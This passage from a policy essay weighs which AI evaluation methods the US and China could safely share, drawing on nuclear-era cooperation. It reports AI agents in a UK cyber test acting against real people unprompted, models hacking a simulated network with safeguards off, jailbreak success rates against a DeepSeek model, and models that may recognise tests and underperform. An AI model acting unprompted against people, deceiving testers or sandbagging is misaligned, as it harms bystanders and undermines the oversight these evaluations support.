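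This comparison covers risks and leaves the specific benefits for later research, so it doesn't show that verification and protocols are the most useful things to share. A protocol is safe to share partly because it contains little that would surprise the partner. Bucknall and colleagues also say that rivals need not avoid cooperating on evaluations, but that category is broad, and a rival would gain very different things from different parts of it.

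### Reporting and incident procedures

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an accident during one of its cyber evaluations. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had taken sustained action against real people without being asked to. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it.

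Two months after AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described what AISI had changed before resuming most of its work. AISI had tightened internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran, and reassessed how its staff designed them. It published this account hoping to help others who do similar work.

A Chinese laboratory could copy all three measures without learning anything about making a model better at hacking. A full record of the agents' actions would be more sensitive, because a reader might be able to repeat them. The partners would therefore need to agree on what an incident report contains and who receives it, as Bucknall and colleagues recommend for any reporting standard.

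The United States might learn as much as it teaches in an exchange with China about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing the idea. This is one reason RAND considered incident reporting and risk management safer subjects than technical work.

### Test administration

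Test administration covers how a test is run, including how many times to repeat it, how to isolate the model and who watches, but not the test's content. Knight and Singer base their proposal on this distinction. They would let American and Chinese experts discuss how to organize a red team, a group that tries to break a model's safety controls, and how to use other AI models in place of human testers, but the experts would not share their specific tactics. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* supports discussing these subjects and recommends regular sharing of research instead of a negotiation over concessions.

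One of Knight and Singer's examples is a laboratory study of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology. Participants with different levels of expertise work in a controlled facility on a harmless experiment that stands in for a dangerous one. Suppose 8 of 40 people succeed using only published literature, and 14 of 40 succeed using the literature and an AI model, so the success rate rises from 20 to 35 percent (invented numbers). A foreign partner can learn how to form the groups, secure the laboratory and calculate the difference without learning any dangerous biology. Sharing the choice of stand-in is more sensitive, because it may hint at which step the experts consider hardest.

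Some of this knowledge is already public. AISI offers a free program called optstop, which runs a test until the results are precise enough. Developers could also use it to measure a new model's progress with fewer test runs, so even sharing a method for running tests gives a rival some help, though the help is small and general.

### Dangerous-capability questions

A test of biological or cyber ability needs tasks, correct answers and a way to grade the results. The tasks can reveal which steps specialists think matter most, and people can learn how to carry out those steps from the answers. Testing may also expose information about a country's own defenses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that studying how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

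A rival could also train a model on the test. Developers often improve a model by giving it tasks, scoring its attempts and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. An automatically graded cyber test supplies both the tasks and the scores. RAND uses this example to show how an evaluation could help build the ability it measures. Even a developer that never trained on the test could use it to measure progress clearly.

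Sharing the questions can also ruin the test. If they end up in a model's training data, the model may score well because it has seen the answers, and its score no longer measures how well it can solve new problems. A tester who shares a question set may therefore both help a rival and lose a useful test.

Whether evaluation methods can be shared without also sharing capabilities depends largely on the subject. Rivals could share questions that check whether a model produces false or biased claims, and they would benefit from each other's knowledge of languages and culture. Questions about pathogens are much riskier to share. A partner with a strong biological research program might learn few new facts from them, but could still use them to train a model.

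### Elicitation methods

Elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do, is the hardest case because measuring a capability takes the same skill as producing it. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks and became useful in evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have since built the phrase into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

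Testers need elicitation because a low score has two possible explanations: the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. A test therefore shows only the least that a model can do. Better instructions, extra tools and further training can all raise the score, and so can more attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has about a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. If the user can recognize the correct solution, repeated attempts make the model much more useful without changing it.

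A developer that is poor at eliciting a model's capabilities may believe that a dangerous model is safe. A rival then has the most reason to help, but its help would also add most to the developer's capabilities. Questions that test for dangerous capabilities are easier to share safely, because a tester can often replace a sensitive subject with a harmless one. But an elicitation method that works on harmless problems may also work on dangerous ones.

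One compromise would resemble the negative guidance that American scientists gave France. An American institute could test a Chinese model and tell its developer only that the model can do more than the developer's own tests found. This would warn the developer while keeping the institute's testing method secret. But it would also give the developer a reason to look for the undiscovered ability, and after several such answers the developer might work out the method.

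Another option is to share a method only once it is widely known. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that models anyone can download trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. This comparison does not show that elicitation methods spread about as fast, but if they do, keeping them secret may lose much of its value within a year. RAND accepts that China's researchers will probably discover most American technical secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress becomes much faster. Older methods are therefore the best candidates for sharing, although a competent partner is also most likely to have them already.

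### Findings about weak safeguards

Safeguards are the controls that make a model refuse harmful requests or that block its harmful answers. Knight and Singer cite American government research on R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Standard methods of getting around safeguards produced harmful responses from the model 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. DeepSeek's model also accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models.

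DeepSeek can see from these figures that it has a problem, and users can see that they should be careful, but the figures do not show how to get around the safeguards. To fix the weakness, DeepSeek would want to see the requests that worked. An attacker would want them too, and some might also work on American models.

A tester can reduce this danger by reporting the finding privately to the developer and publishing only the rate. This works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can fix it for everyone. If people have downloaded the model, nobody can force them to install a fix, so the finding may remain useful to attackers for as long as they have a copy.

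Knight and Singer would allow discussion of controls outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, because experts can describe these without revealing how they built the model. They would exclude methods that require access to the model's inner workings. Their distinction resembles the one between a fence around a warhead store and a lock inside the warhead. External controls do little once somebody has taken the model, just as the fence does little once somebody has taken the warhead.

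### Whether anyone can tell in advance

Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to share, but officials would have trouble applying it. Safety and capability have no common scale, and a 2 percent gain in writing business letters is very different from a 2 percent gain in designing pathogens. Officials would also need both figures before sharing the technique, when nobody yet knows what a rival will do with it.

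Past predictions about whether safety research would also advance AI capabilities would often have been wrong. RAND gives the example of interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Researchers mainly hoped to find evidence of whether a system was safe, but in a few cases their discoveries inspired more efficient designs. The resulting systems were no safer, and developers with few advanced chips, including Chinese developers under American export controls, could build them more easily.

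Reviewers can still judge that a new elicitation method is very likely to improve a model and that a reporting form is very unlikely to. The effect is hardest to predict for research whose results nobody knows yet. If a direct technical exchange seems too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing, much as American and Russian warhead engineers discussed principles when they could not discuss a design.

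### What AISI published about its hardest cyber test

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy without human help. Testers use such networks, called cyber ranges, to measure an AI's hacking ability without harming anyone. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

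| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | | |

Readers can judge how strong the evidence is without seeing the attacks. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 about 5 percent of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Twelve successes in 12 runs are therefore strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network, but not that it always will.

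AISI also published the conditions of the test. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions the public uses. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other limits: no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, the network was small and unlike most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

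All this reveals much about how dangerous the models are and how carefully AISI measured them. A rival also learns that such an attack is possible and roughly what it costs, which may encourage it to try the same with its own models. British organizations needed to know this too, and the National Cyber Security Centre urged them to reassess their defenses.

Other details would be much more useful to an attacker or a competing developer. They include a complete record of the models' actions, the exact weaknesses they found, the tools they wrote, and the instructions and software AISI used to get the best performance from them. A working copy of the range would also be valuable, because a developer could train its own models on it.

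The report also shows the limits of elicitation. Zorz writes that, according to AISI, a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve the results. Publishing that list reveals little, since any competent developer would think of those steps, but describing the best supporting software would reveal much more.

AISI had described an earlier range in similarly general terms, saying that it had 32 steps and about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model first completed that range in April 2026, and by December a model had also completed the much harder Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. With tests going out of date this quickly, officials would have to review every few months what is safe to share.

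### Information barriers for AI tests

An information barrier like those for warheads would have to protect two secrets in an AI test, the owner's model and the tester's questions. It might work as follows:

1. The owner loads the model into a sealed computer that neither side can open alone.
2. The tester loads the questions and a program that grades the answers.
3. The computer runs the test and compares the score with an agreed threshold.
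4. Both sides learn only whether the score was above the threshold, and the computer erases everything else.

Part of this seems feasible, because Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations of test environments that keep the test data private. Checking that the tested item is genuine may be easier with models than with warheads, because software can calculate a short digital fingerprint of a file. The two sides could compare fingerprints to confirm that the model in the sealed computer is identical to one the owner uses elsewhere. They would still need access to that other copy, because otherwise the owner could submit the same weakened model twice.

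The harder problem is that an AI system might recognize a test from its questions and perform below its ability, whereas plutonium gives off the same radiation whether or not an inspector is present. The system's owner could train it to do this, or the behavior might arise unintentionally. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institution backed by the Chinese state, evaluated 18 language models and found warning signs of strategic deception in several, according to Knight and Singer. A tester who can read a model's answers might become suspicious if it fails easy questions, but an information barrier would hide those answers.

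The owner might also learn the questions, for example through a hidden fault in the sealed computer, and then train the next model to fail them. Testers can limit the damage by drawing each test at random from a large collection. Suppose, for illustration, that they have 1,000 questions and use 50 at a time. If the owner learned all 50, on average only two or three of them would appear in the next test. But if every test leaked, the owner would know about 40 percent of the collection after ten tests, so the testers would have to keep writing new questions.

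Elicitation is even harder to combine with a barrier. The nuclear barriers protect their secrets only if the settings stay fixed, but a good AI tester studies each failure and then changes the instructions or tools. Fixing everything in advance may protect the secrets but lead the tester to underestimate the model's capabilities. If the tester may adapt freely, each new result can reveal more about the model, and the model's owner has more chances to learn the tester's methods.

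A barrier could therefore support a narrow claim, such as that a model scored below a threshold on a particular test, but it could not show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A high score would be more informative than a low one, because a model cannot easily fake success on problems it has never seen.

### When competitors test each other's models

In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic, two competing American AI companies, each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites the pilot as an example of cross-testing, which can expose problems that a company's own staff overlook.

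Cross-testing needs little disclosure. The tester can keep its methods private and send questions to the model, which stays on the owner's computers. The owner could still read the questions as they arrive, so the tester has to rely on the owner's promise not to read them or use questions it is willing to reveal.

The exercise shows that commercial rivals can make such an exchange. It is weaker evidence that rival governments could do the same, because both companies operate under American law and the tests focused more on the models' behavior than on their ability to help with weapons. Even these companies had legal worries. Felstead writes that competitors who share information or agree to delay a product may prompt antitrust investigations, and that Anthropic had asked regulators to clarify what kinds of safety cooperation they would permit.

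Governments can sometimes test a rival's model without the rival's cooperation. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports success rates and margins of error from British and American tests of a Chinese model. As allies, Britain and the United States could work together more freely than either could with China. This approach doesn't work for models that a rival has not released, which may be the most capable ones.

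If American and Chinese experts tested a model side by side, a visitor could notice details beyond the written result, such as which failures made a skilled tester try again and which instructions the tester changed first. Ding's argument that complex safety methods require sustained contact also applies to AI, but the know-how that testers pass on may itself be elicitation skill. Bucknall and colleagues add that joint tests may require special access to models and test systems, which a partner could damage or compromise.

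*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends that American national laboratories, including Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center, help organize future dialogues. Their staff know how to meet rivals under strict rules, but they would need AI specialists to tell them when a conversation about testing had started to reveal how to make a model more capable.

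### Whether nuclear safety was ever separable

A supporter of sharing could object that this sets a higher standard for AI than anyone set for nuclear weapons. Even designing a safe container for a plutonium core required sensitive facts about the core, yet the United States and Russia worked together for years. On this view, AI experts should also be able to cooperate without perfectly separating safety methods from sensitive information.

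The objection is right that the separation need not be perfect. It would be unreasonable to reject a shared procedure for reporting accidents because some incident might reveal a little about a model. But the nuclear experts achieved their imperfect separation partly by leaving out the subjects where safety methods were hardest to separate from weapons secrets, apparently including how modern permissive action links (PALs) work.

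By the 1990s American officials also had a better idea of which information was dangerous to share. They had decades of experience in classifying weapon information, and the physics of a warhead was not changing every few months. AI developers are still discovering what their own models can do. Russia's weapon scientists were also as skilled as the Americans. Chinese AI researchers are highly skilled too, but a few months may matter in the AI race, so a small improvement could be worth more to them than another design trick was to Russia's weapon laboratories.

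The nuclear exchanges include close parallels to both the easy and the hard cases in AI. Limits on an agent's internet access resemble Livermore's solvent for old explosives, since both solve a dangerous problem and add little to the partner's power. Elicitation is more like the high-speed computers that American officials refused to let Russia have, since a partner could use either for safety or to build something more dangerous.

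## Secrecy law, ownership and trust in nuclear and AI exchanges

Experts who can explain a testing method without making a rival's AI more capable still need permission to do so, and their listeners have to believe them. The nuclear exchanges depended on secrecy rules that scientists knew well, laboratories that answered to governments, and personal ties that took years to form. AI evaluation lacks some of these conditions, though a few of the differences make sharing easier.

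### Secrecy rules and export controls

An American weapons scientist who met a Russian one in the 1990s could consult a classification guide, which applied the law on Restricted Data subject by subject. The guide limited what the scientist could say, but it also let anyone who kept to the open subjects talk without fearing prosecution.

AI testers have no such guide. Engineers at American companies have usually signed contracts to protect their employers' trade secrets. Test questions about warhead design may fall under nuclear secrecy law. Under American export controls, telling a foreign citizen about controlled technology can count as exporting it, even if the conversation happens in the United States. Published information is generally exempt from these controls.

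The US government can also apply these controls suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats this and other government interventions as licensing in practice. The action concerned models rather than testing methods, but it gives Anthropic good reason to be careful about what its staff tell Chinese colleagues.

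China is closer to having a written list. On October 16 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces. A Chinese institute could therefore discuss a published test, and an American one could send questions to a Chinese model online. An unpublished method for testing agents might need a license.

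Cooperation on AI does not necessarily require a secrecy law like the nuclear one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and hired hackers under controlled terms. It suggests, for example, letting a few audit team members see certain material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

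Such agreements work partly because a company can sue an auditor who breaks one, but an American company would have little hope of enforcing one against a Chinese state institute. For rivals, a short list of approved subjects would probably be more useful, like the four that American officials allowed in the 1990s exchange with China. Officials could write such a list for AI testing fairly quickly, but they would have to revise it often.

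### Who owns the models and the testing skill

The US government owned the country's nuclear weapons, the secrets and the laboratories, so Energy Secretary James Watkins could let American weapons scientists start talking to Russian ones in 1991. No American official can send OpenAI's or Anthropic's testers to Beijing in the same way, because the companies own the leading models and employ many of the people who know how to test them.

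Government testers also depend on the companies. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who give outsiders access to confidential information usually do so through individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the testers publish. A government institute may therefore know how a model failed a test but have promised not to tell anyone else, including a foreign rival.

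In China, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also own leading models, but the state has a firmer legal right to information about them. Since August 2023, China has required developers of public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people to register them and pass a security assessment before release. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. American officials might therefore have less information to offer a partner than Chinese officials would.

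The contrast with nuclear laboratories is only partial, since the University of California managed Los Alamos and Livermore under government contracts in the 1990s. Oracle, a private company, also opened its code to Russian experts, but it had a product to sell. An AI company would gain much less from teaching a Chinese competitor to test for dangerous abilities, unless it feared that a disaster with a competitor's model would bring strict regulation for everyone.

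Government could pay for the work, as it did for Russian locks and cameras, or have its own staff do it. It could also start with methods its own institutes have developed. Britain's AISI publishes some of its tools, which shows that public testers can share useful tools without a company's permission.

### Copying, counting and guarding

Stolen plutonium leaves a gap in a store's inventory, but a thief can steal a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) by copying a computer file, so nothing is missing afterwards.

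The copying can also be quick. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and the company stores each one in a single byte (both figures are illustrative). The file is then one terabyte, and a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second can move it in

1,000,000 megabytes / 100 megabytes per second = 10,000 seconds

or less than three hours. Guards at the gate would not see anything leave.

Help with guarding buildings was one of the safest kinds of nuclear cooperation, but it is a weaker model for AI. The United States paid for fences in Russia because both governments feared the same thieves, such as terrorists and dishonest employees. American and Chinese AI developers have to treat each other's governments as possible thieves. Advice on protecting model weights from criminals could still help both, but each would be reluctant to describe its actual defenses to the other.

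Copying also has advantages for evaluators, however. Two institutes can test identical copies of a model at the same time and compare results, which they could not do with a single warhead. Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so American testers can examine those models without China's permission and without having to keep the weights secret. The most capable American models cannot be downloaded, so Chinese testers cannot examine them in the same way.

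The chips that train and run large models are easier to count because they are physical objects and big data centers need a great deal of power. Some researchers hope that chips could confirm what a computer is running without revealing the model, which would make them somewhat like an information barrier. But counting chips would reveal little about what a particular model can do, just as counting centrifuges would not reveal how well a country's warheads work.

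### How quickly secrets age

Warhead designs stay sensitive for decades because the weapons remain in service and the physics does not change. AI methods lose value much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change a model or the software around it. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

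This strengthens the case for sharing methods only after a delay. Suppose that a method for getting the best performance from a model loses half its value to a competitor every six months. After a time t in months, the share of its value that remains is

(1/2)^(t / 6)

After 18 months, only an eighth is left. The six-month half-life is invented, and nobody has measured a real one. But AISI found that downloadable models trail closed ones in cyber ability by well under a year, which suggests that rivals catch up quickly.

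Waiting to share a method is worthwhile only if its safety value lasts longer than its competitive value. By the time a method no longer helps a competitor build a better model, it may also no longer help that competitor test its newest one. A procedure for isolating a model during a test probably meets this condition, since it does not depend much on which model is being tested, but a set of instructions written for one generation of models probably does not.

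Some AI secrets also stay sensitive for as long as nuclear ones. A test question that reveals a difficult step in making a pathogen remains dangerous after the model it was written for is obsolete, because the biology stays the same. An institute that routinely released its old tests would need to hold such questions back.

The American and Russian governments took two years to turn a proposal for weapon safety talks into a signed agreement. If AI negotiators took as long, the testing methods they agreed on could easily be out of use by the time they finished. They would do better to agree on who meets, how often and under what rules, and leave the choice of methods to the testers.

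### Agreement about the danger

American and Russian officials already agreed that a stolen warhead would be a disaster, but experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes from AI are and which ones deserve attention first.

Official Chinese documents nevertheless take catastrophic risks seriously. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a nonbinding document from China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), includes two dangers that also worry American specialists, AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction and humans losing control of AI. China's existing rules deal mainly with more ordinary problems, such as harmful content and weak security.

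California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks. California's law lists these risks as help with biological or similar weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control. On paper, the two countries therefore have much the same concerns.

Their leaders sound less alike. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported in September that President Xi Jinping had urged AI safeguards at the White House while President Donald Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Leaders who see a rival's technology as the danger have less reason to help improve it than leaders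 who fear an accident neither side wants.

But people who disagree can still cooperate, and contact can reduce their disagreement, as American visits reduced Chinese doubts about nuclear terrorism. AI specialists don't have to settle whether a model could escape human control before they compare ways of testing whether it helps with biological attacks. They would only need to agree that the danger of its helping with such attacks is real enough to test for.

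### The testing bodies and their contacts

Trust between weapons scientists grew over years of joint work. For AI, the people who would have to build such ties work in very different organizations:

| Body | Position | Work that bears on an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Part of NIST, the standards agency in the US Commerce Department | Tests advanced models, including Chinese ones |
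| METR | Private American research group | Tests companies' models and, in OpenAI's case, the monitoring of its agents |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Government regulator | Registers AI services and requires security assessments |
| TC260 | National standards committee | Writes safety standards and emergency guidelines |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Government-affiliated institute | Tested 15 models that write computer code and rated two as high risk |
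| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institution | Evaluates models and published a framework for catastrophic risks |

CAISI has no single Chinese counterpart. The regulator has legal authority, the standards committee writes the rules, and the institutes do much of the public technical work. A broader body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, convened the July 2025 meeting where Chinese companies updated their safety commitments, but an American official would still have to find out who could approve an exchange of tests. In the 1990s, the American weapons laboratories could write to one Chinese academy and expect it to answer for its own scientists.

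CAISI's place in the Commerce Department may also trouble the Chinese, because the department enforces the controls that keep advanced chips out of China. A Chinese tester could reasonably wonder whether a weakness revealed to CAISI would be used to argue for stricter controls. Firmly separating CAISI's testers from the export officials would help, though a Chinese visitor could not easily check that separation.

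Chinese testers have already adopted American methods without any official exchange, by reading what Americans published. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, recommend testing models' biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, two public sets of questions that American-led teams developed. Their framework sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release.

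Specialists in different countries also write papers together. Researchers from three Chinese universities, Oxford and Williams College in Massachusetts worked on the paper by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues. But writing a paper together is very different from testing a model side by side, where each person can see how the other handles a surprising result. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it did not publish the evaluations, so foreign testers could learn little from them.

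### The allied testing network

The United States has much closer technical ties with its allies. In November 2024, it helped form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The first members were government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China. The members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises.

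Institutes need this practice because two competent teams can reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different questions or count success differently. Allied testers are working on these differences together, which builds the kind of familiarity that American and Russian engineers acquired in the 1990s. They can also exchange more sensitive details than rivals could.

If Chinese officials saw the network as a club that writes rules for others, it could make an exchange with China harder. It could also make one safer, because allied institutes could try out a shared procedure among themselves and remove the sensitive parts before offering it to China. They might also invite Chinese observers to part of an exercise, as Russian specialists observed part of the inspection of the American smallpox laboratory.

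### Chinese proposals for joint testing

In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, published a report containing a detailed proposal. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. The contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and several foreign organizations, but none from an American government body or leading American AI developer.

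The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends starting with an exchange of evaluation methods and joint evaluations. Countries would later explore recognizing each other's results. In more detail, it suggests the following:

- **Common descriptions:** Testers would agree on how to classify risks, record test conditions and present results.
- **Shared tests:** They would develop questions and data sets together, including tasks for high-impact risks.
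- **Joint attacks on models:** They would try to break models' safeguards together under controlled conditions.
- **Incident contacts:** Specialists in each country would have agreed deadlines for responding to an alert and rules for separating confidential information from public information.

The first and last items resemble the protocols that *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* considered relatively safe. Shared tests and joint attacks are riskier because they could reveal test questions and elicitation skills. "Controlled conditions" might reduce that risk, but the proposal does not describe the controls in any detail. It favors small pilot projects, which would let both sides find out whether the controls work before committing to more.

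Zeng and his colleagues also judged how well 24 countries, including the United States and China, were prepared for AI risks. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The figure is based on public documents and may miss confidential arrangements, but it suggests that rivals would have few working models to copy.

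The report covers only nonmilitary uses and includes a disclaimer that it does not represent any country's position, so an American official could not treat it as an offer from Beijing. Still, people at important Chinese companies and institutes took part in the project, which openly recommends joint testing. A Chinese official who wanted to support an exchange could cite the report.

### The official talks of 2026

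Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to begin talks on AI. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a sensible argument to make in Washington, but it may make Chinese specialists more guarded.

The first session took place within trade negotiations in September, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That added AI to a schedule both governments already kept. It also made trade officials responsible for the subject, who also handle tariffs and whose colleagues write the export controls.

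Xi then made a state visit to Washington. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the leaders had not reached a formal AI agreement. Late that night, September 25, the White House announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

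ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which make almost the same commitments in different words. The United States calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and promises another exchange "by" November, while China calls it AI and promises one "in" November. The difference in vocabulary may be harmless, but testers who want comparable results will have to define more exactly what they are testing.

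Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the channel or what each side would have to report. AISI's accident, in which agents took action against real people during a test, may not have been serious enough to qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

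On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centers.

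Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent described one of them the next day, saying both leaders wanted a human involved before any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

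Bessent did not mention any exchange of testing methods in his account of the summit. One may have begun privately, and a few weeks is a short time for such work. The warhead agreement took years, but weapons scientists were already visiting each other's laboratories while their governments negotiated. No comparable visits between American and Chinese government testers appear in the public accounts of the 2026 talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
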